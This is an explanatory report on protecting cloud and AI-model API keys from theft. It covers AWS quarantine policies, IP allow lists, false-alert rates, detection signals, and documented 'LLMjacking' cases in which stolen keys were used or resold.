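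A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, posted some AWS keys on GitHub as decoys and began to receive alerts within minutes. Almost all the attempts to use the keys came from a single company. Even an alert from a decoy key doesn't prove that the caller is a criminal, since security companies and researchers also test the keys they find.

Microsoft customers can protect the evidence by sending the perimeter's logs to a storage account or an analysis workspace, then giving investigators access to the copy while keeping suspect credentials out. However, the perimeter's rules restrict the export of an AI resource's own diagnostic logs only for requests that use Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Logs of requests made with API keys can still leave the perimeter, so Microsoft advises customers who want full coverage to use Entra ID.

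### The AWS quarantine policy

The best-documented quarantine is AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3, a permission policy that restricts a credential. AWS attaches it to an IAM user, a named identity inside a customer's account, when that user's credentials "have been compromised or exposed publicly". An unregistered address does not trigger it. A common trigger, according to *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024), is a key that AWS finds by scanning public code on GitHub.

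AWS does not publish everything it looks for. In *Rethinking What You Need to Do When Your Access Keys Are Compromised*, Ichino draws on experience in technical support at a Japanese AWS reseller. Ichino has the impression that AWS quickly notices when someone uses a key from an unusual location to ask which identity it belongs to, but has no data to confirm this. If this is right, network origin plays some part in detection, but AWS decides what is unusual without a list of the customer's registered ranges.

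The policy denies about 100 named actions or groups of actions. They include starting virtual machines, creating users, and reading or deleting stored files. Three of the entries cover the ways of running a model on Bedrock:

- `bedrock:InvokeModel` covers ordinary calls.
- `bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream` covers streamed answers.
- `bedrock:CreateModelInvocationJob` covers batch jobs.

Two other Bedrock entries stop the user from getting access to more models. The policy also prevents the user from creating, changing or deleting access keys. A thief therefore can't use the quarantined key to create a new one, and the owner needs a different identity with administrator rights to replace the quarantined key.

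AWS says this approach protects the account "without entirely disabling the exposed key", a step that could disrupt production systems. But quarantine can also disrupt companies that run AI models on AWS. A chatbot that calls Bedrock as the quarantined user stops working as soon as AWS attaches the policy, and so does a program that reads files from S3 as that user. AWS accepts some disruption to block the actions that thieves most often use to run up charges.

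### Why a list of denied actions leaves gaps

A quarantined user can still perform every action that their other policies grant and the quarantine does not deny.

If a user may only call Bedrock models, no permissions are left. If the user is an administrator, *G* contains nearly everything AWS offers, and removing about 100 entries leaves most of it. Leaked keys often belong to administrators. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports on tests of keys that had appeared in public. Truffle Security could read the attached policies of 1,157 users with working keys, and 976 of them had full administrator access. The share of administrators among all leaked keys may be lower, because administrators are more likely to have permission to read policies.

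The list also goes out of date. AWS wrote the first version of the policy in August 2020 and has not edited it since, so it includes no actions for Bedrock, which launched in 2023. A user with only that version can still run models if other policies allow it. In October 2024 AWS added about 29 actions to the second and third versions, including five for Bedrock. Clark, who works at the security company Sysdig, points out that attackers had already used all five.

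An address-based rule can instead deny everything except a list of exemptions. An AWS example denies an IAM user every action from outside the company's networks except those covered by 14 entries, mostly for databases. From an unregistered address, the user can perform only actions that are both in *G* and exempt. The rule also covers new AWS services without an edit.

### The dispute over leaving the key active

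Critics don't think the quarantine is enough. Datadog's *Known compromised IAM user access key*, written about the second version, warns that an attacker can still do a wide range of dangerous things if the user's permissions allow them, and urges owners to deal with the key as soon as possible. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarises cloud economist Corey Quinn's argument that the policy leaves far too much available. It also notes that Quinn's argument is based on reading the published policy, not on a demonstrated attack.

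AWS doesn't really deny this. It told IT Brew (*‘DetentionDodger’ tool finds leaked AWS credentials*, 2024) that the policy restricts high-risk actions that could lead to losses from fraud, "but it is not a security tool", and that denying everything would probably harm customers' production systems. A spokesperson told ITPro (*Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed*, 2026) that quarantine reduces the risk to customers without disrupting their IT.

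The disagreement is mostly about what should happen when the owner does nothing. Truffle Security found the quarantine policy on 929 of the 7,590 IAM users whose leaked keys still worked on August 10, 2026. The true count is probably higher, since most of the users weren't allowed to read their own policies. Of the 929, 112 had the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left the keys active for about three years or more.

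These keys still authenticate because AWS designed the policy to let a key keep working. The policy was meant to give owners time to replace a key, but in these cases it has lasted for years. Many of the keys don't seem to support a production system. Among the accounts behind leaked keys whose spending Truffle Security could read, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents. Disabling a key to an account like that would hardly disrupt anyone. AWS's caution is easier to defend for the few much busier accounts, including nine that spent over $10,000 that month.

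Google made the opposite choice for service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves to Google Cloud. Since June 16, 2024, Google has by default disabled keys it finds in public (Liu and Martucci, 2024, *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*). Liu and Martucci acknowledge that this might interrupt production systems, so customers can choose the `WAIT_FOR_ABUSE` setting, which leaves an exposed key active unless someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud.

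AWS offers an optional tool that deletes exposed keys automatically, so customers of either company can have the stricter response. But owners who ignore warnings are unlikely to install it. Google's default protects them better, though it risks an outage for someone who didn't know about the setting.

### Disable first or replace first?

The owner of a suspect key has to disable it and replace it. Disabling it first stops the thief, but also stops any legitimate program that uses the key. The owner can keep the program running by replacing the key first, but this gives the thief more time.

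In an older AWS guide, *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, Kruse says the choice depends on what the key can access. If it gives access to sensitive data, the owner might disable it at once. If it can only read data meant to be public, the owner can switch to a new key before disabling the old one. A key for an AI model may not give access to sensitive data, but a thief can run up a large bill with it, which is also a reason to act quickly.

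AWS's standard notice, which Ichino reproduces, recommends that customers create a second key, move the application to it, then deactivate the old key and delete it once everything works. *AWS leaked credentials*, a runbook from a team at the UK's Ministry of Justice, describes a faster procedure in which staff delete the whole user, tell the team that runs the service, and then create new credentials.

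According to AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*, the owner of a long-term Bedrock key can deactivate it (which is reversible), reset it to give it a new secret value, or delete it. Taking these steps through the API requires AWS credentials, so a thief who has only the Bedrock key can't reactivate it. Short-term keys expire within 12 hours and can't be deactivated directly. To stop one sooner, the owner attaches a deny policy to the identity that generated it.

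The owner of a stolen API key can also start by denying requests from unregistered addresses. If production requests come from registered addresses and the thief's do not, the thief loses access while the application keeps running, and the owner can replace the key without rushing.

### From the first alert to release

Suppose a company runs a support bot on Bedrock from servers whose egress addresses are in 203.0.113.64/27. The bot uses a long-term API key that belongs to its own IAM user. A monitoring program compares the source address in each CloudTrail record with that range but doesn't block any requests. The times below are invented.

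1. **02:14, first request.** A caller at 198.51.100.9 uses the key, and Bedrock answers. The security team made this decision in advance when it chose to log mismatches and not refuse them.

2. **02:25, alert.** The monitoring program notifies the engineer on call. It follows a rule that the security team wrote, so no one has to make a decision at this point.

3. **02:40, verification.** The engineer compares the address and user agent with the company's approved locations and programs, as AWS recommends, and contacts the owner of the bot. The engineer decides whether the alert is real. Here nobody recognises the address.

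4. **02:50, restriction.** The engineer attaches a policy to the bot's user that denies requests from outside 203.0.113.64/27. The security team has authorised engineers on call to do this because the bot keeps working. If the suspicious requests had come from inside the range, the only effective step would have been to deactivate the key, which would also stop the bot. The owner of the bot should decide that, or agree in advance when an engineer may do it alone.

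5. **03:05, evidence.** The engineer copies the logs to storage that the bot's user can't change. CloudTrail's default history keeps management events for only 90 days, so the security team decides how long to keep the copy.

6. **09:30, replacement.** The owner of the bot creates a second key, installs it on the servers and deactivates the old one. If part of the bot fails, the owner can reactivate the old key while looking for the cause. The address rule still keeps the thief out.

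7. **11:00, search for other access.** The security team looks for users, keys and permissions that the thief might have created, and then for anything those new identities created in turn. It also looks for temporary credentials. Kruse warns that replacing a key does not cancel temporary credentials that someone has already made from an AWS access key, and that some can last for up to 36 hours.

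8. **The next day, release.** The security team decides that the incident is over, and the owner deletes the old key. The team can remove the address rule, but it has good reason to keep it, since the bot has run under it for a day without trouble.

If AWS finds the key in public before the customer acts, AWS itself decides on the restriction and attaches its quarantine policy. It then opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice in the customer's AWS Health Dashboard. The customer replaces the key, checks the account and confirms this in the support case. AWS tells customers not to remove the policy themselves and to follow the instructions in the case.

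On Google Cloud, the customer decides when to re-enable a service account that it has disabled. Google Cloud tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes after disabling the account, or longer if they have extended the lifetime of tokens. Access tokens for service accounts can't be revoked and by default remain valid for up to 60 minutes, so a stolen token could start working again if the account were re-enabled sooner.

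## How many alerts are false, and how are they sorted?

An alert about an unregistered address is false if the caller was allowed to use the key. The number of false alerts depends mainly on how often a company's own programs and staff send requests from new addresses. A server with one fixed egress address hardly ever does, while laptops, phones and some cloud services may do so every day.

### Why legitimate callers change address

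Large cloud systems change too fast for anyone to keep a list of their addresses by hand. tl;dr sec's *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS* summarises a talk by an engineer at Netflix, which ran hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at a time. Their addresses changed constantly, and AWS took several hours to return a full description of the machines, so any list was out of date by the time it was complete.

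Small companies can have the same trouble on serverless platforms, where the hosting company runs a customer's code on whichever machines are free. The customer may not know or control the egress address. Failover sites also introduce new addresses.

How often staff working from home set off false alerts depends largely on their internet provider. RIPE Labs, a site run by the internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East, reported in 2016 that Deutsche Telekom gave customers a new address every 24 hours and Orange in France every week. None of the 20 providers it found with a fixed schedule were in North America. A developer in Bonn could therefore set off an alert every morning, far more often than a colleague in Boston.

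Travel causes more address changes. *Utopia of the Seas*, a cruise ship, gets its internet connection from several Starlink satellite dishes. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) recorded 10 public addresses there, all belonging to Starlink's Miami hub. A passenger's address changed when the ship's router moved the device to another dish, and could change even when the dish and hub stayed the same.

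IPv6 addresses change even faster, because regularly replacing their last 64 bits has been best practice for decades, according to *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025). On mobile networks, *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (2025) found that only 748 of 497,191 IPv6 addresses (0.15%) stayed with the same device for 24 hours.

The ranges that providers assign to households are more stable. In *Address Assignment Practices in IPv4 and IPv6*, Strowes used devices that report their public address every 15 minutes and found that IPv6 assignments last longer than IPv4 ones on most networks. Registering a household's /64 should therefore avoid many of these alerts. However, some routers on Deutsche Telekom's network move between several /64s inside a /56, so the /56 is the better unit to register there.

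The broadest measurement of how often people change IP address comes from Facebook. *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior* (Li and Freeman, 2020) found that the median user had 6 IPv4 addresses in a week, and the median IPv6 user had 9 IPv6 addresses. Among the user-address pairs seen on one day, 66% of the IPv4 pairs and 84% of the IPv6 pairs had not appeared in the previous 27 days. These figures are for people with phones, and production servers change address much less often. But a company that registered its staff's addresses one by one would have to update the list constantly.

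### When thousands of people share an address

Internet providers have run short of IPv4 addresses, so many put their customers behind a second layer of address translation, called carrier-grade NAT. Hundreds or thousands of households may then share one public address.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, used the logs of a large content delivery network (a company that serves web pages from machines around the world) to measure how common it is for many subscribers to share an IP address. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly once a day, so they looked for this daily wave in each address's hourly request counts. Tests on connections with one subscriber per address suggested that the wave appears reliably once at least 50 to 100 subscribers share an address.

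By this measure, only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, but they sent 41.1% of IPv4 requests. Their share of requests was 29% in Europe and more than half in Asia and Africa. In IPv6, massively shared blocks sent about 5.6% of requests.

Shared IP addresses cause false alerts when a security system judges an address by its reputation. An employee may appear behind an address that a stranger used for an attack an hour earlier. In *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 article from the internet company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. The customers had little reason to do so, because the median share of requests that Cloudflare classed as automated was 4.8% for carrier-grade NAT addresses and 4.7% for the rest, and the mean was lower, at 7% against 13.1%.

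A company with staff in Lagos and London should therefore expect more false alerts from Lagos than from London. Registering a shared address would stop these alerts, but it would also let through requests from everyone else who uses that address.

### The base-rate sum

Even a small rate of new addresses produces many false alerts when nearly all requests are legitimate. The numbers in this example are invented. A company sends 1,000,000 legitimate requests a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, come from unregistered addresses. A thief with a copied key sends 200, all from unregistered addresses. If every such request raises an alert, the share that is theft is

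200 / (1,000 + 200) = 0.167, or about 17%

The check has caught all of the thief's requests, but five in six alerts are false. Investigating the 1,200 alerts at ten minutes each would take 200 hours, and more would arrive the next day.

A team can instead raise one alert for each combination of key and network, where a network means all the addresses of one operator, such as a particular internet provider. Suppose the 1,000 legitimate requests come from 40 such combinations:

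| One alert for each | False alerts | Theft alerts | Total | Share that is theft | Work at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 17% | 200 hours |
| Key and network, thief on one network | 40 | 1 | 41 | 2.4% | Under 7 hours |
| Key and network, thief on 20 networks | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% | 10 hours |

The second row covers the same requests as the first, and one person can now get through the alerts in a day, so the fall in the share of theft from 17% to 2.4% doesn't mean the detector is worse. In the third row, the thief spreads the requests over 20 networks to look less conspicuous, and the share rises to 33%. A percentage of false alerts therefore means little without the unit of counting.

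Grouping can also delay finding the thief. An analyst who opened the 1,200 single-request alerts in random order would need to open about six, on average, to reach one of the thief's. With 41 grouped alerts, only one of which is the thief's, the average is 21. The grouped alerts therefore need sorting, and a first step is to put those with the most requests at the top. Here the thief's alert covers 200 requests, while the others average 25.

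The 0.1% affects the share of false alerts as much as the unit does. If the company sent nearly all its requests through fixed egress addresses and only 10 legitimate requests a day came from elsewhere, 95% of the single-request alerts would come from theft.

The example also assumes that theft happens every day. If it happened on only one day a year, the company would get 365,000 false single-request alerts and 200 true ones over the year, so 0.05% of these alerts would be true. Most teams would have stopped reading them long before the theft.

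### Signals that separate the cases

Reviewers can quickly look up who owns the network. If a developer's key is used from a home internet provider in the developer's own city, the alert is probably harmless. Use from a hosting company that nobody at the firm uses is more worrying, but it isn't proof of misuse, because an employee with a privacy tool can appear to be calling from a data centre. Hsu and colleagues traced 12% of massively shared IPv4 traffic to cloud providers, largely because proxy services run there.

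An analyst can also check when the address first appeared in the company's records. An address that several of the company's programs have used for a year is more likely to belong to a forgotten office than to a thief. A first appearance is weaker evidence, because Li and Freeman's figures suggest that people routinely connect from new addresses, though it would be unusual for a server with fixed egress.

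Use from two distant places within a short time is stronger evidence, at least for a key that belongs to one person. No one can travel from London to Singapore in 20 minutes, but a user's IP address can appear to change location while the user stays put. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a set of "impossible travel" alerts, modelled on real ones from a university, for studying how analysts work. The set includes 19 true alarms, as well as 12 false ones caused by servers or hosting services, 8 by mobile devices and 7 by VPNs. The researchers chose these numbers, so the set illustrates causes of false alarms but not how common each one is. A production key installed on servers in two regions is normally used from both at the same time.

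The client software named in a request's user agent can add to the suspicion, although a caller can fake it. Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, has an alert for requests from Kali Linux. That system is popular with both security testers and attackers, so the requests may come from a tester the company hired.

A sudden request for the list of available models is suspicious, because thieves often want to know what a stolen key can do, while a support bot normally calls the same model all day and has no reason to ask. However, OpenAI's sample request for testing a new allow list also asks for the list of models. An administrator who follows the advice and tests from every environment will therefore look like a thief, so the analyst should check whether anyone changed the network settings that day.

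Spending is the signal that managers notice. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) recommends recording normal request volumes and token use (the amount of text the models process), including regular peaks such as month-end, and comparing current use with that record. Auth0, which sells login software, expects most thieves to use a key as heavily as they can before they lose it. A billing alert comes only after the money is spent, and a thief who keeps usage low may never trigger one.

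### Combining the signals into a score

Websites have faced a similar problem with stolen passwords for years, and some combine such signals into one number. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested a method of this kind on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a service run by the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. For each feature of a login, such as the address or the browser, the method computes a ratio:

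(how common the value is among all users) / (how common it is in this user's own history)

The score is the product of the ratios and a factor for how likely attackers are to target this user. A high score means the login would be unusual for this user but not for people in general.

The same sum works for an API key. In this invented example, the key's usual network supplies 1% of all customers' requests and 50% of the key's own, which gives a ratio of 0.02. A new network also supplies 1% of all requests, but the method assumes only 0.1% for this key, so the ratio is 10. The usual client software has a ratio of 0.25 and an unfamiliar program one of 50. The last factor is the same for every request with the key, so it can be left out:

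| Network | Client software | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 0.005 |
| Usual | New | 1 |
| New | Usual | 2.5 |
| New | New | 500 |

With a threshold of 100, a stranger using a different program triggers an alert, but an employee who takes a laptop to a hotel doesn't. With a threshold of 2, both trigger alerts. Multiplying treats the signals as independent, which they often aren't. For example, a developer who moves a program to a new host may change the network and the client software together, and would also score 500.

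In the Telenor data, legitimate users rarely had to give further proof, even when Wiefling and colleagues set the method to block more than 99% of attacks that used the right password and imitated part of the user's normal behaviour. With a simpler method that checked only for exact matches in the user's history, a tiny change in the threshold cut the share of VPN-using attackers stopped from 96% to 53%.

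These results probably overstate how well the method would work as a check on API keys. When a login looks suspicious, a website can email the person a code, but a program making an API request can't complete that kind of check. The endpoint has to allow the request, refuse it or ask the key's owner, who may not reply right away.

### How GuardDuty decides

One GuardDuty finding comes close to an allow list that maintains itself. AWS issues temporary credentials to each virtual machine that has a role, and normally only that machine should use them. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, the finding `InstanceCredentialExfiltration` has two versions:

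- `OutsideAWS` means that a machine outside AWS has used the credentials. Its severity is high.
- `InsideAWS` means that the request came from an address or private endpoint that belongs to a different AWS account. Its severity is high, or medium if that account is affiliated with the customer's own.

The customer doesn't have to register any addresses, since AWS knows which machine received the credentials and which account owns each of its addresses. Legitimate traffic can still trigger the finding. Some companies route their cloud traffic through a gateway in their own building, so it reaches AWS from outside, and others send traffic from many accounts through one shared account. Staff may also have had a legitimate reason to copy the credentials to another machine.

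When an alert involves another AWS account, AWS suggests finding out whose account it is and whether it is affiliated with the customer, then contacting the owner of the credentials. If the credentials' owner doesn't recognise the account, the customer should treat the credentials as potentially stolen. In its general instructions for suspect credentials, AWS recommends asking specific questions, such as whether the user made this call at this time from this address. A general question about recent work would be much easier to answer wrongly.

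GuardDuty has two ways to stop repeated false alerts. The customer can write a suppression rule that matches both the type of finding and the address range of the company's gateway. This rule works like an allow list, so a range that is too wide will hide thefts. GuardDuty also automatically classifies repeated activity from the same outside host as expected and stops reporting it. This spares analysts many repeated alerts, but it could also help a thief who stays on one host after the team has overlooked the first alert.

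This finding doesn't cover long-term API keys, which aren't tied to a particular machine. For those, GuardDuty has more general "anomalous behavior" findings, based on the caller, location and operation together. According to AWS's *Finding details*, an analyst can see which features were unusual, both for the user and for the whole account, and how often each normally occurs. "Frequent" means daily to weekly, "infrequent" means a few times a month, and "rare" means less than once a month.

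AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity* describes a user who successfully listed database tables and looked up database backups. That activity alone gets a low severity rating. But the requests came from a network that nobody in the account had used before, and database operations were not among the 20 most common for this user or for the account as a whole. AWS considers the combination highly suspicious. It also notes that a run of refused calls can be a bad sign, because an attacker may be testing what the credentials allow.

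AWS introduced this model in 2021 and reported that it had cut the average number of such alerts by over 50% compared with AWS's older detector, while covering over 300% more activity. Most of the remaining alerts could still be false.

Netflix handled constantly changing addresses more simply. Its detector assumed that the first use of each temporary credential was legitimate, tied the credential to the address that use came from and raised an alert if another address appeared. Because the credentials lasted about six hours, the detector covered all of them within that time, without a list of Netflix's addresses. If a thief used a credential first, the real server would set off the alert when it used the same credential, so the theft would still come to someone's attention. The method needs exceptions for private endpoints, for calls that AWS makes on the customer's behalf and for machines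 that gain a new address. It is much less suited to a permanent key that dozens of servers share.

### When the false alert is a refusal

In enforced mode, a false alert means that a legitimate program stops working. In *401 ip_not_authorized on Render*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Nik_24 describes a program that worked on a local machine but got a 401 error of the type `ip_not_authorized` with the same key on the hosting platform Render. Nik_24 confirmed that the key was active, billing was on and the settings on Render were correct, then tried making the program prefer IPv4, but the error continued. Nik_24 also couldn't find an allow list in the account's settings. Someone replied with a link to the organisation's allow list page.

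It is unclear from the post who had restricted the key, but the most likely explanation is an allow list that the developer lacked permission to see. Managing the list requires specific permissions, which OpenAI includes in the organisation owner's role, so in a company the person who gets the error often can't fix it. A note to developers before the list goes live, explaining who can add an address, would save them time checking keys and billing.

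To keep such failures small, OpenAI advises customers to look up their egress addresses, including those of test systems and the servers that automatically check new code, and then enable the list for one non-critical project before applying it to the whole organisation. This partly substitutes for a log-only mode, although that project's requests can still be refused. OpenAI also recommends keeping a tested route from an allowed address, so that an administrator can tell a wrong entry in the list from a broken key.

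The last step is to send a request from each environment. A change can take up to 15 minutes to apply, so a test that succeeds two minutes after an administrator turns the list on may have succeeded only because the list was not yet in force. The same delay may apply when an administrator finds a mistake and turns the list off, so a busy service could keep failing for another 15 minutes.

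## Would an allow list have stopped known thefts of model access?

An enforced allow list sometimes blocks a company's own programs. Whether that is worth it depends on how many thieves the list would also block, which depends on where thieves send their requests from. Published reports rarely give the victim's addresses, but several describe the thief's, and a company can usually tell that a rented server in Tokyo or a stranger's home connection isn't part of its network.

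This crime is commonly called LLMjacking. According to a report by the cloud security company Sysdig, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Sysdig coined the term for illegally accessing a language model, most often with stolen cloud account credentials.

### From a stolen key to a monthly subscription

Sysdig described its first case in May 2024. According to a copy of the report in Malware News' *LLMjacking*, someone used stolen cloud credentials with a user agent that matched OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that relays other people's requests. Its operator loads it with a pool of keys, and users send their requests through it without seeing the keys.

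In several months of monitoring in 2024, Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock by attackers, about 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reported that attackers' use of an expensive model could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Some of the stolen access powered sexual role-play chatbots. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that none of the victims studied by the security firm Permiso had kept full logs of the questions and answers. An address check can run without that text because it uses only the source address.

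Thieves now get keys by searching public code, buying passwords that malware has collected from infected computers, and planting malicious packages that developers install. According to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), a group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake sign-up portal where people pasted in a working access token, which let the group bypass both passwords and multifactor authentication.

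A thief then has to find out which keys work. In one case Google investigated, the thief tested each key by requesting a single token of output. The victim's detection tools missed these tests. An address check could have caught them, because it treats all requests from an unregistered address the same way, however little output they ask for.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes much larger losses in cases handled that year by Mandiant, its incident response business. As quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), the report puts fraudulent charges at over $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and at $1 million in total for some organisations before they cut off access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport.

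Google found that some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access through relays, which it calls "LLM Mixers". For roughly $60 a month, subscribers to one such relay, Jet Night, are promised use without a limit. Google thinks that stolen keys supply the access. In the Jet Night case, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that the service left one victim with nearly $1 million in model charges.

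Unit 42, the research and incident response group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar trade through "transfer stations", many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. The buyers are often developers who want cheap access. Others may want to train their own model on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Unit 42 has seen thieves add exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and those cases led to nearly $1 million in charges.

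In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court. It accused them of stealing Azure OpenAI customers' API keys and using a relay and a program called de3u to let others generate images that broke Microsoft's content rules.

Resale makes an address check more useful in one respect, because the endpoint receives all the subscribers' requests from the reseller's relay, even though the subscribers may be in fifty countries. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* notes that relays hide where requests originate. This makes the users harder for an investigator to find, but it doesn't help the relay pass an allow list, which only checks whether the relay's address is one of the customer's.

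Unit 42 recommends network boundaries for this reason and says they prevent the use of compromised keys in a transfer station. That should be true of a station that runs on its own servers. However, Unit 42 doesn't describe a case in which a boundary stopped a transfer station, and its article also promotes Palo Alto Networks' products.

Its list of evidence includes 12 addresses that sent malicious API requests. An allow list would have refused requests from all 12. Three of the addresses are close neighbours (38.46.219.162, .163 and .166), so a customer who had put one on a deny list might have received the next request from the address beside it.

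### Decoy credentials and a ten-second test

A small experiment gives unusually precise evidence of where these tests come from. A researcher who writes as hrbrmstr runs decoy servers with a colleague, Glenn Thorpe. The servers offered visitors a file named `.env`, in which programs often keep their secrets, containing AWS credentials that looked real (hrbrmstr, 2026, *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*). The credentials belonged to a role that was denied every action, and any attempt to use them raised an alert.

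From August 29 to September 3, 2026, an operator using six Google Cloud addresses took 52 or 53 sets of credentials (the post gives both figures). The operator's script searched for AWS credentials and for the files where popular AI tools, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Aider, store their keys.

The script also used between 43 and 473 false user agents in each run. Many copied those of crawlers that AI companies use to read the web, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and xAI's GrokBot. xAI publishes the address range of the real GrokBot, so a site owner could have exposed a fake GrokBot by comparing the visitor's address with that range.

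On August 29, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds after the decoy issued them, it made 19 calls to Amazon Nova Micro, a cheap model on Bedrock. On September 3, a machine in Brussels took one set and called the model once, also after ten seconds. AWS denied all 20 calls. The post gives timings for no other model calls, so the ten-second figure comes from only two events.

That is still far faster than in Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Thieves began probing the keys after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest, according to GBHackers (2025). These times measure something slightly different from the ten seconds, because Entro's thieves had to find the leak first. An owner who learns of a leak after nine minutes has at least a small chance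 to revoke the key before anyone tries it, but ten seconds is too short for that. An allow list is in force before the theft, so its protection doesn't depend on how fast the owner reacts.

AWS refused the calls in hrbrmstr's experiment because of the role's deny-all policy, without an address check, so the experiment doesn't test an allow list. But the recorded origins make it possible to work out which calls different lists would have blocked.

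hrbrmstr identifies a second operator as a campaign called Bucklog. It used servers in AWS to test stolen credentials, mostly by checking the account's limits for sending email and text messages, and made 34 calls in one second. The last column of this table shows what would have happened to these calls under each list if the list had also covered those services.

| Registered ranges | Model calls from Google Cloud | Bucklog's calls from AWS |
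|---|---|---|
| The company's own egress range, 203.0.113.64/27 | Refused | Refused |
| Every address in Google Cloud | Let through | Refused |
| Every address in AWS | Refused | Let through |

An administrator might register a whole cloud because the company's programs run there and their egress addresses keep changing. Tests from the company's own systems would all succeed, but the list would also include millions of addresses that anyone, including a thief, can rent. Registering only one of the cloud's regions would help a little, but a company that registered the Brussels region would still have admitted one of the two machines that tried the model. It is better to reserve a fixed egress address and register only that.

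The thieves in this experiment only read a file. They did not control the decoy server, so they couldn't send requests from its address. Someone who can run programs on a company's server can send requests from that server's address, so a narrow allow list would not stop them.

### Keys stolen from a vendor

In October 2026, at least nine companies that host models or run developers' programs disclosed break-ins. The attackers searched the settings where customers had stored their secrets, especially for keys to AI models. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz examined what happened to two enterprise keys afterwards.

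The keys had been used heavily from the infrastructure of one of the compromised vendors. The first sign of theft came within 30 minutes of the break-in, when someone at a residential IP address tried keys from several organisations within one minute. Each test was a single request to Bedrock. Requests for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but those for the cheaper Opus 5.5 succeeded.

For the next few days, a small program made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that the keys still worked. A monitor for unusual volume would probably have missed a hundred extra calls on such a busy key. A check of the address's reputation might have missed them too, since an ordinary home address doesn't look like a source of attacks. But the first test call would have failed a check against the vendor's addresses.

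Four days after that test, the thief tried one call per model from a rotating pool of dozens of addresses. A few hours later, a program on a residential address checked the account's limits and 22 seconds later began sending requests in bulk. Over 30 hours the thief made about 800,000 calls, first from that address and then from a hosting company's. About 90% succeeded. AWS slowed or refused only about 6% of the calls for exceeding its rate limits, because the key's policy allowed the thief to spread the load over many regions.

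Every call whose origin Read and McCarthy describe came from a home connection, a proxy or a hosting company. An allow list containing only the vendor's egress addresses would most likely have blocked them all. Even in log-only mode, it would have warned the customer four days before the expensive usage began.

However, the customer would have needed to know the vendor's addresses, and the vendor would have had to keep them stable. Some hosting platforms send many customers' traffic through the same addresses, so a thief could pass the check by opening an account on one of them, though that would take more effort than using a home connection.

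### How much a log-only check would let through

Four days' warning is unusual. If thieves start using a key at full speed, a company that only logs unregistered addresses has to respond while charges are adding up. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in the first two minutes.

Suppose that an engineer takes 30 minutes to notice an alert, decide that it is real and block the key. That is quick for the middle of the night. At each case's average speed, the thief would get roughly this many requests through:

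| Case | Reported requests | Average per minute | In 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and McCarthy, stolen vendor key | About 800,000 in 30 hours | 440 | 13,000 |
| Google, Jet Night | Over 500,000 in under 8 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 31,000 |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 in 2 minutes | Nearly 100,000 | Nearly 3 million, if the burst continued |

The cost of these requests depends on the model and on the length of the questions and answers, so the table is a better guide to speed than to money. In the first two cases, an engineer who responded quickly would have prevented most of the loss. In the CrowdStrike case, nobody would have read an alert and acted on it within two minutes, so only an enforced rule or a strict spending cap would have helped.

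This somewhat changes the argument about false alerts. A log-only rule makes sense while a company is finding its own forgotten addresses. After that, keeping a production key with fixed egress in log-only mode has little benefit, and a thief could send tens of thousands of requests with it before anyone intervenes.

### Thefts that an ordinary list would have missed

In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used the AI service. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the attackers broke into cloud accounts and then enabled the models. A company that sends no requests to a model has no reason to register addresses for it.

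A broader rule could have helped these victims. The simplest AWS example denies every action on every service from outside the company's ranges, so a thief using the company's credentials from elsewhere couldn't even turn the models on. But few companies would write that rule with AI models in mind, and it could break their own systems in more ways than a list for one API could.

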